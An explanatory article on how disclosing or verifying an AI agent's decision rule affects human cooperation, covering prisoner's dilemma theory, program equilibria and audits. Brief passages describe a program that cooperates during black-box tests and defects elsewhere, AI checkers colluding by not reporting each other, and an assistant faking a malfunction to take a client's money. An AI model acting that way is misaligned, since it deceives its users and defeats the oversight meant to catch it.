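# Policy transparency and human cooperation with AI agents

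## Telling people what a machine is and telling them what it will do

In research on human cooperation with AI agents, policy transparency means letting people see the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. This research draws on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on experiments in which people play for money with human and machine partners. Policy transparency matters in practice because companies now let software deal with outsiders. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms with suppliers of low-margin goods, without a human approving the deals. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, describes agents closing deals at scale while companies still work out how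 much authority to give them.

An agent that must say it is an AI may lose cooperation it would otherwise get. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes this as a recurrent but not universal finding in the field. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) found that bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but lost this advantage once people knew they were bots. A company could avoid that loss by not disclosing that its agent is an AI, but it would then be deceiving the people it deals with.

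Showing people how the machine decides is a more honest remedy, if it works. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues distinguish openness about how machines decide from openness about whether they are machines. They tested only the latter, and suggest that later experiments try, among other things, describing a bot's learning abilities and "prosocial tendency".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the theory and many of the experiments are based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The payoffs below, in points, come from *Facing the Grim Truth*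 (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026). The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| Person defects | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

A supplier and a retailer's purchasing agent can face roughly this situation every week. The supplier can ship the full order or skimp on it, and the agent can pay promptly or contest the invoice. Both benefit from an honest trade, but each gains more by cheating an honest partner.

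Whatever the partner does, the person earns more by defecting, getting 120 points instead of 75 if the partner cooperates and 30 instead of 15 if the partner defects. In game theory terms, defection dominates cooperation. The same holds for the partner, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 30 each, though they would get 75 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the players took turns defecting while the other cooperated, each would average 67.5 points a round, which is still less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

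### Repetition and four standard policies

Most business relationships last longer than one exchange, and the prospect of another round affects whether people have reason to cooperate. If both players know that round ten is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in round ten, hence none in round nine, and so on back to the first round. Theorists therefore usually let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability and written δ (delta). With δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and the players never know in advance that a round will be the last.

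In a repeated game, a player needs a policy, or decision rule, which fixes an action for every situation the player can meet. Four policies recur throughout the literature.

- Always cooperate means cooperating in every round, whatever the partner does.
- Always defect means defecting in every round.
- Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.
- Grim trigger means cooperating until the partner defects once, then defecting for good.

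Suppose a person defects in round 2 and cooperates in every other round, against a machine that follows each policy in turn. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Machine's policy | Machine's moves, rounds 1–5 | Person's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 420 |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 90 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 360 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 240 |

Steady cooperation would have earned the person 375 points against every policy here except always defect. Compared with that, the single defection gains 45 points against always cooperate, loses 15 against tit-for-tat and loses 135 against grim trigger. Someone who understood grim trigger would at least have kept defecting after round 2 and earned 285 points. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are conditional policies, meaning their cooperation depends on what the other player does. This gives a selfish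 partner a reason to cooperate.

Against grim trigger, cooperating in every round earns 75 + 75δ + 75δ² + …, which sums to 75/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 120 once and 30 in each later round, or 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). The two sums are equal at δ = 0.5, and cooperation earns more if the partner is more patient than that. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 375 points and defection 240; at δ = 0.25, cooperation is worth 100 and defection 130. When δ is above 0.5, two players who both follow grim trigger are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

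A partner can sometimes work out a simple policy by playing against it, which is a crude sort of transparency. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of such policies in the early 1980s, thought that tit-for-tat won partly because it was so clear. Later results count against this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in the closest replication of his tournaments, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, and the two highest-scoring policies were much more complicated.

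### Not knowing which policy the partner follows

Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium at any δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) point out in *Playing Against the Machine* that which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Strategic uncertainty means not knowing which policy the other player follows.

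Its effect is easy to work out if the partner can follow only grim trigger or always defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) uses this simplification in its survey of experiments. A person who tries grim trigger against a partner who always defects loses 15 points in the first round, and must weigh that loss against the gains if the partner cooperates. With the payoffs above, at δ = 0.55 trying grim trigger is worthwhile only if the person thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the partner follows it too. This threshold falls to 50% at δ = 4/7 (about 0.57), 40% at δ = 0.6 and 10% at δ = 0.8. From δ = 4/7 upwards, cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning that it is the better choice for someone who has no idea which of the two policies the partner follows.

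Human players seem to respond to this risk. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, about 56% of people cooperated in the first round of their seventh repeated game when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 16% when it was not. Temperament may matter too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found in *Coordination and Cooperation* that people who take the risky but efficient option in a simple coordination game are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games.

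The arithmetic suggests that seeing the partner's policy should matter more at δ = 0.55 than at δ = 0.8. At δ = 0.55, a person needs 60% confidence that the partner follows grim trigger to justify cooperating, and someone who learns and believes that it does becomes certain. At δ = 0.8, a calculating person needs so little confidence that the same information should change few decisions. But people don't always calculate, and information about a machine may also change how they feel about it.

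### Identity disclosure, policy disclosure and policy verification

Discussions of AI transparency often conflate three things that are distinct in the supplier's case. In this hypothetical case, a sales manager at the supplier exchanges messages with the retailer's purchasing agent.

The opening message may state that the sales manager is dealing with an AI. This is identity disclosure, which means telling people that their partner is a machine without explaining how it decides. She still does not know what will happen if a delivery arrives short.

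The retailer may go further and publish the agent's rule, which is policy disclosure. The agent pays the first invoice promptly. After that, it pays promptly if the last delivery was complete and contests the invoice if the last delivery was short. This rule is tit-for-tat applied to invoices. The supplier can now work out what a short delivery would cost her, provided that the published rule is the real one.

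Policy verification gives her grounds, beyond the word of the machine or its maker, to believe that the machine follows the published rule. An independent auditor might inspect the program and confirm that the retailer runs only that program. Or a third party might hold the retailer's money and release it according to the rule. A long payment record that fits the rule would be weaker evidence, since the retailer could change the software at any time.

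Verification matters because a retailer that plans to contest every invoice has just as much reason to publish a friendly rule as one that plans to pay. Without some check, the published rule is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that takes nothing to make and binds nobody. The same problem arises with people. The philosopher David Gauthier imagined "transparent" players whose intentions others can see, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect such players to follow through when they would gain more by not doing so. The encyclopedia finds the idea more convincing for designed agents, whose policy is an algorithm rather than a resolution they might abandon when it is time to act. If both players are programs that can read each other, they can cooperate even in a single round, which is the idea behind program equilibrium. A purchasing agent and a human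 supplier are in a less symmetrical position, because only the agent has code that can be read.

According to Anwar and Georgalos, an AI's messages should help people coordinate if its stated intentions are informative about what it then does and the human finds them credible. Either condition can fail without the other. The sales manager may trust a false rule and lose money, or dismiss a true one and lose a good customer. A full test of policy transparency would therefore compare people who know only that their partner is a machine, people who also know its rule, and people who can also check that rule. Existing experiments seem to cover only parts of that comparison, so any answer has to combine their results.

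### Doubt and exploitation

Whether seeing the rule should help depends on why people cooperate less with machines. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) give two explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*. People may doubt that the machine will cooperate, and hold back to protect themselves. Or they may expect it to cooperate, but mind less about taking advantage of it than of a person. Guilt and the prospect of an angry look discourage people from cheating each other, but as Karpus and colleagues remark, a self-driving car cannot give anyone such a look. Both explanations can be true, even of the same person.

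A simple calculation shows how much the two kinds of disclosure differ. Suppose a person plays a single round with the payoffs above, and the guilt of cheating a cooperative partner is as bad for her as losing 60 points. Cheating a cooperator then leaves her with 60 points, less than the 75 from cooperating, so she cooperates if she thinks her partner is at least as likely to cooperate as not. If she thinks a machine has a 40% chance of cooperating, she defects out of doubt, but she would cooperate if she were convinced that it would too. This is the case for disclosing the machine's policy, and for verifying it if she would not take the machine's word.

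If guilt takes only 20 points off her payoff for cheating a cooperative machine, she still gets 100 points, and she defects whatever she believes. Telling her that the machine will certainly cooperate only makes defection more attractive. Defecting earns her 15 points more than cooperating if she is sure the machine will defect, and 25 more if she is sure it will cooperate. Without guilt, the second figure is 45. The philosopher Ophelia Deroy, the 2021 study's senior author, warned in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people who realise a robot will be "cooperative no matter what" will use it for their own ends.

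This attitude may be more common in some countries than in others. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both.

Deroy's warning applies most directly to a machine that cooperates unconditionally. In a repeated game, a person who learns that the partner always cooperates can take 120 points in every round by defecting, instead of 75 by cooperating. If the disclosed policy is grim trigger and δ is above one half, even someone with no scruples about exploiting machines can see that she will earn more by cooperating. If δ is below one half, she can see that defecting earns more.

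Conditional policies also have loopholes. If the purchasing agent's published rule counts a delivery as complete when it is up to 2% short, a supplier who reads the rule can ship 98% of the order every week and still be paid on time. A supplier who didn't know the tolerance might send the full amount.

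## Theory when both sides can read each other's decision rule

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the standard model of how players who can read each other's policies can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this model, called a program game, each player submits a computer program without knowing which program the other will submit. Each program then receives the other's source code and returns an action, either cooperate or defect, and the players collect the payoffs for the two actions.

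A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. It is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of actions.

The model assumes that each program reads the code the other player will actually run, so a player cannot show a friendly program and run a hostile one.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

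Tennenholtz's cooperative program is very short. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot and credits Howard and McAfee with describing it before Tennenholtz.

```
CliqueBot(partner's code):
    if partner's code is identical to CliqueBot's code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

CliqueBot can make this comparison because a program can be written to reproduce its own text, a trick called quining. The table below shows what two players earn if each submits either CliqueBot or a program that ignores the other's code. The payoffs and their order are the same as before.

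| | Partner: CliqueBot | Partner: always cooperate | Partner: always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: CliqueBot | 75, 75 | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |
| Person: always cooperate | 15, 120 | 75, 75 | 15, 120 |
| Person: always defect | 30, 30 | 120, 15 | 30, 30 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 75. If one player submits any other program, her partner's CliqueBot defects and she earns at most 30. In the ordinary game, she could defect against a cooperating partner and earn 120. Here she can't, because changing her program also changes what her partner's program does.

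CliqueBot is brittle, though. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs. Writing one in C++ and the other in Python would do the same. If a supplier and a retailer bought their agents from different vendors, they would probably end up with 30 points each even if both wanted to cooperate. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved partners, but as Barasz and colleagues object, someone would have to draw up the list in advance, and the program still could not judge a newcomer.

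### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program responds to what the partner's program does, regardless of how its code is written. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the partner will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so they can express "this program cooperates with FairBot" as a statement of arithmetic, which FairBot tries to prove from standard axioms.

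FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner will cooperate too. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists for a program that defects, so FairBot defects against an always-defecting program and no program can exploit it. When the partner always cooperates, the proof is simple and both cooperate.

The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both searches will fail. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty essentially this question. Around 95% guessed that the programs would defect, usually reasoning that a proof would have to show that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on without end.

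Both programs cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Both FairBots would find it, and both would then cooperate, because it shows each of them that its partner will cooperate.
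2. Anyone who reads the two programs can follow step 1, and the formal system can prove it. So the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Q be the sentence "If Q is provable, then P is true". Logicians know how to construct such sentences in arithmetic.

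1. Suppose Q has a proof. The system can check that proof, and so can also prove that Q is provable. Combining this with Q gives a proof of P. So if Q is provable, P is provable.
2. For the FairBots, if P is provable, then P is true. So if Q is provable, P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Q itself, so the argument has just proved Q.
4. Q is therefore provable, and by step 2, P is true.

The system can carry out each of these steps, so it has a finite proof of P. The self-reference in Q replaces the endless chain that the students expected.

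Barasz and colleagues assumed that programs could search for proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search for proofs up to a fixed length, and showed that two FairBots with this limit still cooperate if it is high enough. Checking every possible proof would take far too long in practice, because the time needed grows exponentially with proof length. Critch and colleagues suggest that the programs could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, which would let them finish in a fraction of a second.

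FairBot avoids CliqueBot's main weakness. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they reason from different axioms.

### Why the default matters

Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse, a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never takes advantage of a cooperating partner, but two CUPODs defect against each other. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

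Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because they understand each other poorly, while each would defect if it could predict that the other would. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, each may predict defection and defect as a result. Even mutual, completely reliable transparency can therefore destroy cooperation. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to become more like FairBot before making themselves transparent.

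For its owner, FairBot has a different shortcoming. It earns 75 by cooperating with programs that always cooperate, when it could earn 120 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but it exploits unconditional cooperators. Deroy's warning about benevolent machines therefore applies even without human psychology. Unlike an unconditional cooperator, FairBot can publish its code without being exploited.

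### Simulating the partner

Proofs may be of little use for modern AI systems. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead simulate its partner by running the partner's code to see what it does. But if two programs both start by simulating each other, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes.

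Telling a program to do whatever its partner does isn't enough either. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) observe in *A commitment folk theorem* that if both players commit to matching each other, they might both cooperate or both defect, and the commitments don't determine which. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves both problems with a little randomness. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise it simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's move. If two such programs meet and ε is 0.1, each simulation has a 10% chance of being the last, so the chain is about ten programs deep on average. The program at the bottom cooperates and each program above copies the one below it, so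 the two programs always cooperate with each other.

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates 10% of the time with a program that always defects, and defects the other 90%. The defecting program therefore earns 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 30 = 39 points, compared with 75 for a program that always cooperates. A program that cooperates half the time earns about 64. With these payoffs, no program earns more than 75 as long as ε is at most 0.25. If ε is higher, a program that occasionally defects earns more than 75, because the ε-grounded FairBot too often cooperates without checking what the other program does.

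Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, but the simulation takes the place of the previous round, so the players don't need to have met before. But the program is slightly exploitable. Against a partner that always defects, it earns 28.5 points on average, while FairBot would earn 30.

Researchers disagree about which approach is more practical. Cooper and colleagues favour simulation, while Critch and colleagues argue that a search that tries the most promising proofs first could be faster. But players may not need to use the same approach to cooperate. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium.

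### Many equilibria, including bad ones

Kalai and colleagues asked what readable commitments could achieve in any two-player game. They consider commitment devices in general, where a device chooses a player's action based on which device the other player has chosen. In one example, divorcing spouses can each be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can go without a lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. The lawyers must be able to recognise each other's type, but nobody has to read any code.

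Their commitment folk theorem shows that, with a rich enough set of such devices, a pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach it by coordinating, and it must give each player at least as much as the other can't prevent her from getting. This is true even though both players remain free to play without any commitment. The "folk theorem" for repeated games gives the same set of payoffs, so readable commitments can substitute for repetition.

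In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player can always get at least 30 points by defecting. The theorem therefore covers the outcome where each player gets 75, but also much less equal ones. Suppose the two devices jointly toss a coin. On heads both players cooperate, and on tails the retailer defects while the supplier cooperates. The retailer averages 97.5 points and the supplier 45. The supplier has no reason to deviate if the retailer's device would respond by defecting, since she would then get at most 30.

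Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 30 against one that always defects. Players who read each other's code can see which policy the other has submitted, but they must still choose their own policies without knowing what the other will choose, which is the same coordination problem that players of a repeated game face.

Programs make this problem less severe. A player who tries grim trigger against a defector loses 15 points, but one who submits CliqueBot or FairBot against an always-defecting program loses nothing, since she earns 30 either way. She therefore risks little by attempting cooperation, at least if her program can read its partner perfectly.

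### Partial transparency

Companies rarely see all of each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models partial transparency by giving each program a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the partner might have submitted. A "transparency map" specifies which belief a program receives for each program its partner could submit. At full transparency, the belief identifies the partner's program with certainty. At zero transparency, the belief is the same whatever the partner submits, and the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

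Information helps only if it reveals something about how the partner will behave. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the partner but acts differently, the only equilibrium outcomes in pure strategies (where neither player chooses randomly between programs) are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Their example is black-box testing, where the partner sees only how a program behaves in certain tests. A player can then submit a program that cooperates in those tests and defects everywhere else. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

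This is a precise version of the argument that policies should be verified because a published rule adds nothing if the retailer can depart from it unnoticed.

Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations to see how much transparency is needed for cooperation. They used a library of eight programs, including programs that always cooperate or always defect, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, CUPOD, and four programs that simulate their partner against simple opponents. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector gained 3 and its partner lost 1.

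Transparency ranged from 0 to 1 and was the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes. The programs also varied in how cautious they were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least an 80% probability to its partner being one it would cooperate with under full transparency. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, depending on whether the information was about how programs behave or how their code is written.

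| Caution | Threshold, information about behaviour | Threshold, information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More transparency thus made cooperation sustainable for more cautious programs. But an equilibrium can exist without anyone reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations using replicator dynamics, a simple model of evolution or imitation in which programs become more common when they earn more than the average. Once transparency reached the threshold, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. At caution 0.8, with information about behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 switched every population from defection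 to cooperation.

At full transparency, all 1,000 populations with random starting mixes reached full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. Unconditional cooperators usually survived alongside it, though defectors could invade a population made up only of unconditional cooperators.

These results depend on which programs are included. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs, one of which defects only against FairBot, the share of populations reaching full cooperation fell to 97.5%. The thresholds also depend on an assumption about how long a proof must be to show that another search for a proof will fail, which is an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher caution levels cooperative equilibria also appear in isolated ranges of low transparency, so more transparency could sometimes remove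 a cooperative equilibrium. Under either assumption, mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

The underlying match-up results are reliable because Duclaux and colleagues proved them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on the same open problem. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues showed that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, so CUPOD is exploited because it cooperates by default. They also found that a PrudentBot with limited proof length exists, but whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, depends on the same open problem.

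Duclaux and colleagues consider cooperation between AI agents dangerous in some settings, since agents assigned to check each other's work might collude by not reporting each other.

### People have no source code

Program games suit software agents but not people. Critch describes reading each other's source code as "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) already studies language models in such games.

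The supplier's sales manager in the earlier example might deal with the retailer's purchasing agent in a single exchange. She can read the agent's program, or pay someone to read it for her, but she has no program to submit in return. If the agent runs CliqueBot, it defects because she is not a copy of it. If it runs FairBot, it defects because it finds no proof that she will cooperate. An ε-grounded FairBot has no program to simulate. These conditional programs work well between machines, but an agent running one would contest her invoice whatever she shipped, so once she had read the code she would have no reason to ship the full order.

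She could have her company submit a program of its own, or hire an agent with a known way of working, like the flexible lawyer. Critch and colleagues suggest that whole organisations could be nearly readable. Inspectors from each would examine the other's policies, staff and culture, then sign a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would not bind either organisation, so it would work only if each already had a firm policy of cooperating once it knew the other would.

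A machine can inspect little about a person acting for herself beyond her past behaviour and what she says she will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a situation closer to hers, in which only one side can read the other.

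## Theory when only the machine's decision rule can be read

The sales manager can read the purchasing agent's program, but the agent cannot read her plans. Whether reading the program gives her a reason to cooperate depends mostly on whether the agent's move can depend on hers. Suppose for now that she cares only about her own points and is certain that the retailer runs the program she has read.

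### Whether the machine can respond

If both sides move at once in a single round, reading the agent's program doesn't lead the human to cooperate. The agent learns nothing about her plans, so it cannot reward her for cooperating. If it always cooperates, she defects and earns 120 points instead of 75. The model of Duclaux and colleagues covers this case because it gives each player a separate transparency map. Her map identifies the agent's program exactly, while the agent's map reveals nothing about her. She gains by defecting whatever the program does, so the retailer does best with a program that defects, and both end up with 30 points.

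The result changes if the agent moves second. Suppose the supplier ships first and the agent copies her move, paying promptly for a full order and contesting the invoice for a short one. She now earns 75 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. The agent only has to check the delivery, so it doesn't need to predict anything about her.

Repetition also lets the agent respond to the human's move, but only in the next round. Against a grim trigger program, cooperating gives the human a higher expected payoff than defecting if the continuation probability δ is above 0.5.

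| Machine's visible rule | Setting | Person cooperates | Person defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | One round, both move at once | 75 | 120 |
| Copy the person's move | One round, machine moves second | 75 | 30 |
| Grim trigger | Repeated, δ = 0.8 | 375 | 240 |
| Grim trigger | Repeated, δ = 0.25 | 100 | 130 |

A more forgiving rule requires a higher δ to sustain cooperation. If she reads that the agent plays tit-for-tat, she can defect once, gain 45 points, and then restore cooperation by accepting 15 points instead of 75 in the next round. She comes out ahead if 60δ is less than 45, or δ is below 0.75. At δ = 0.6, she earns about 202 points by alternating between defection and cooperation, compared with 187.5 by always cooperating and 165 by always defecting. A retailer that publishes tit-for-tat when δ is between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore exposes its agent to exploitation that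 grim trigger would deter.

### When learning the rule changes a decision

A player who hasn't read the program must weigh the 15 points she would lose by cooperating, if the agent always defects, against what she would gain if it plays grim trigger. That gain is (90δ − 45)/(1 − δ) points over the whole game, compared with defecting throughout.

The table shows how much confidence she needs, and how much each side gains if she learns that the agent plays grim trigger and switches from defection to cooperation.

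| δ | Confidence she needs | Her gain from switching | Retailer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 60% | 10 | 115 |
| 0.57 | 50% | 15 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 22.5 | 127.5 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 135 | 240 |

Disclosure matters most when the future is short, and it can help over a wider range of δ when the human doubts that the machine plays grim trigger. If she gives grim trigger a 50% chance, learning the rule changes her decision only when δ is between 0.5 and 0.57. If she gives it a 5% chance, the upper limit rises to 0.88.

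But disclosure most easily changes the decisions that matter least to her. At δ = 0.55, switching earns her only 10 points on top of about 157, so a slight dislike of the machine, or the trouble of reading its program, could outweigh the benefit. The retailer gains more than ten times as much, which gives it good reason to make the rule easy to read and to pay for any audit itself.

### How credible the rule must be

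Suppose the retailer says its agent will copy her move. This is true with probability v, and otherwise the agent always defects. If she ships the full order first, she expects 75v + 15(1 − v) points. If she ships short, she gets 30 either way. Cooperation is therefore better when v is above 0.25.

That threshold is low because she could lose only 15 points and could gain 45. If the agent claims to play grim trigger, her confidence in that claim must reach the level shown in the table above, because an agent that makes the claim falsely is, from her side, an agent that always defects. How much verification a published rule needs therefore depends on the game as well as the rule.

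The claim alone may not raise v. Suppose only 20% of retailers run agents that copy the supplier's move, but all of them say they do. After hearing the claim, v is still 20%, and the supplier should ship short. Suppose an auditor then inspects every agent, clearing all the honest ones and exposing a quarter of the dishonest ones. Of every 80 agents that pass, 20 are honest, so v rises to exactly 25%. Even a poor audit can therefore be enough, as long as dishonest retailers don't respond to it by becoming more numerous or harder to catch.

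### Slightly unreliable readings

A famous result in game theory suggests that small errors in reading a commitment could do far more damage than this. A player who moves first can often gain by visibly committing to an action, as when a firm commits to a high output and a rival responds by producing less. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that this advantage disappears if the second player observes the commitment with even a slight error.

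His argument carries over to the purchasing agent. Suppose an auditor reports whether the agent copies her move or always defects, and 1% of the reports are wrong. If she is certain that the retailer runs the copying program, a report that it defects must be a mistake, so she ignores it and cooperates. But then the retailer can switch to a program that always defects and earn 120 instead of 75, so copying can't be part of an equilibrium in pure strategies. In the only such equilibrium, the agent always defects and she ships short whatever the auditor reports, just as if there were no audit.

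Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997, in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, that this result depends on ruling out random choices. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose randomly, that gives nearly the full value of commitment when errors are rare.

In the example with 1% errors, the retailer runs the copying program about 97% of the time. The sales manager cooperates after every good report and after about half of the bad ones. When she sees a bad report, there is still a 25% chance that the agent copies her, so she is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Her leniency after bad reports makes the retailer indifferent between running the copying program and not running it. She averages about 73 points and the retailer almost 75. With 10% errors, the retailer runs the copying program only 75% of the time, and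 the averages fall to 60 for her and 72 for the retailer, which is still far better than 30 each.

Economists disagree about which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens gave a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the mixed one. But Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, found that all but one of several models of learning and evolution could lead to the outcome without commitment in Bagwell's example. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in almost all games of this kind, at least one outcome of the error-free game approximately survives small errors. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, found that experienced players in the laboratory came close to the outcome with commitment.

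Bagwell's result looks like a weak argument against imperfect audits, because it requires someone so sure of the retailer's honesty that no report could change her mind. People dealing with an unfamiliar machine are rarely that sure. The audit in the earlier example raised credibility from 20% to 25% because its reader started out doubtful.

### Paying to check

Reading a program also takes time and money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second player must pay even a small cost to observe the first player's action, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe it. The problem resembles Bagwell's. A customer who already believes she knows what the program does won't pay to check it, and a retailer that expects no checks has no reason to be honest. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are somewhat less than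 fully rational.

Kovařík and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for situations that depend on trust. In their example, Alice considers hiring an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could instruct it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice has no way to check, so she doesn't hire it. Bobble then shares some of the code, so she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn what it will do.

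Always checking can't be an equilibrium, because Bobble would then always be honest and Alice could save the $7,000 she spends on checking. Never checking can't be one either, because Bobble would then always steal. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice simulates the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing if she walks away. Walking away also remains an equilibrium, with Bobble cheating so often that checking isn't worthwhile.

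The same reasoning applies to a purchasing agent that moves second. Suppose the sales manager can give up a few points to learn whether the agent will copy her move or always defect. In the equilibrium with checks, she checks half the time and otherwise ships the full order without checking.

| Cost of a check | How often the agent always defects | Her average | Retailer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
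| 1.5 | 10% | 69 | 75 |
| 3 | 20% | 63 | 75 |
| 6 | 40% | 51 | 75 |
| 9 | 60% | 39 | 75 |

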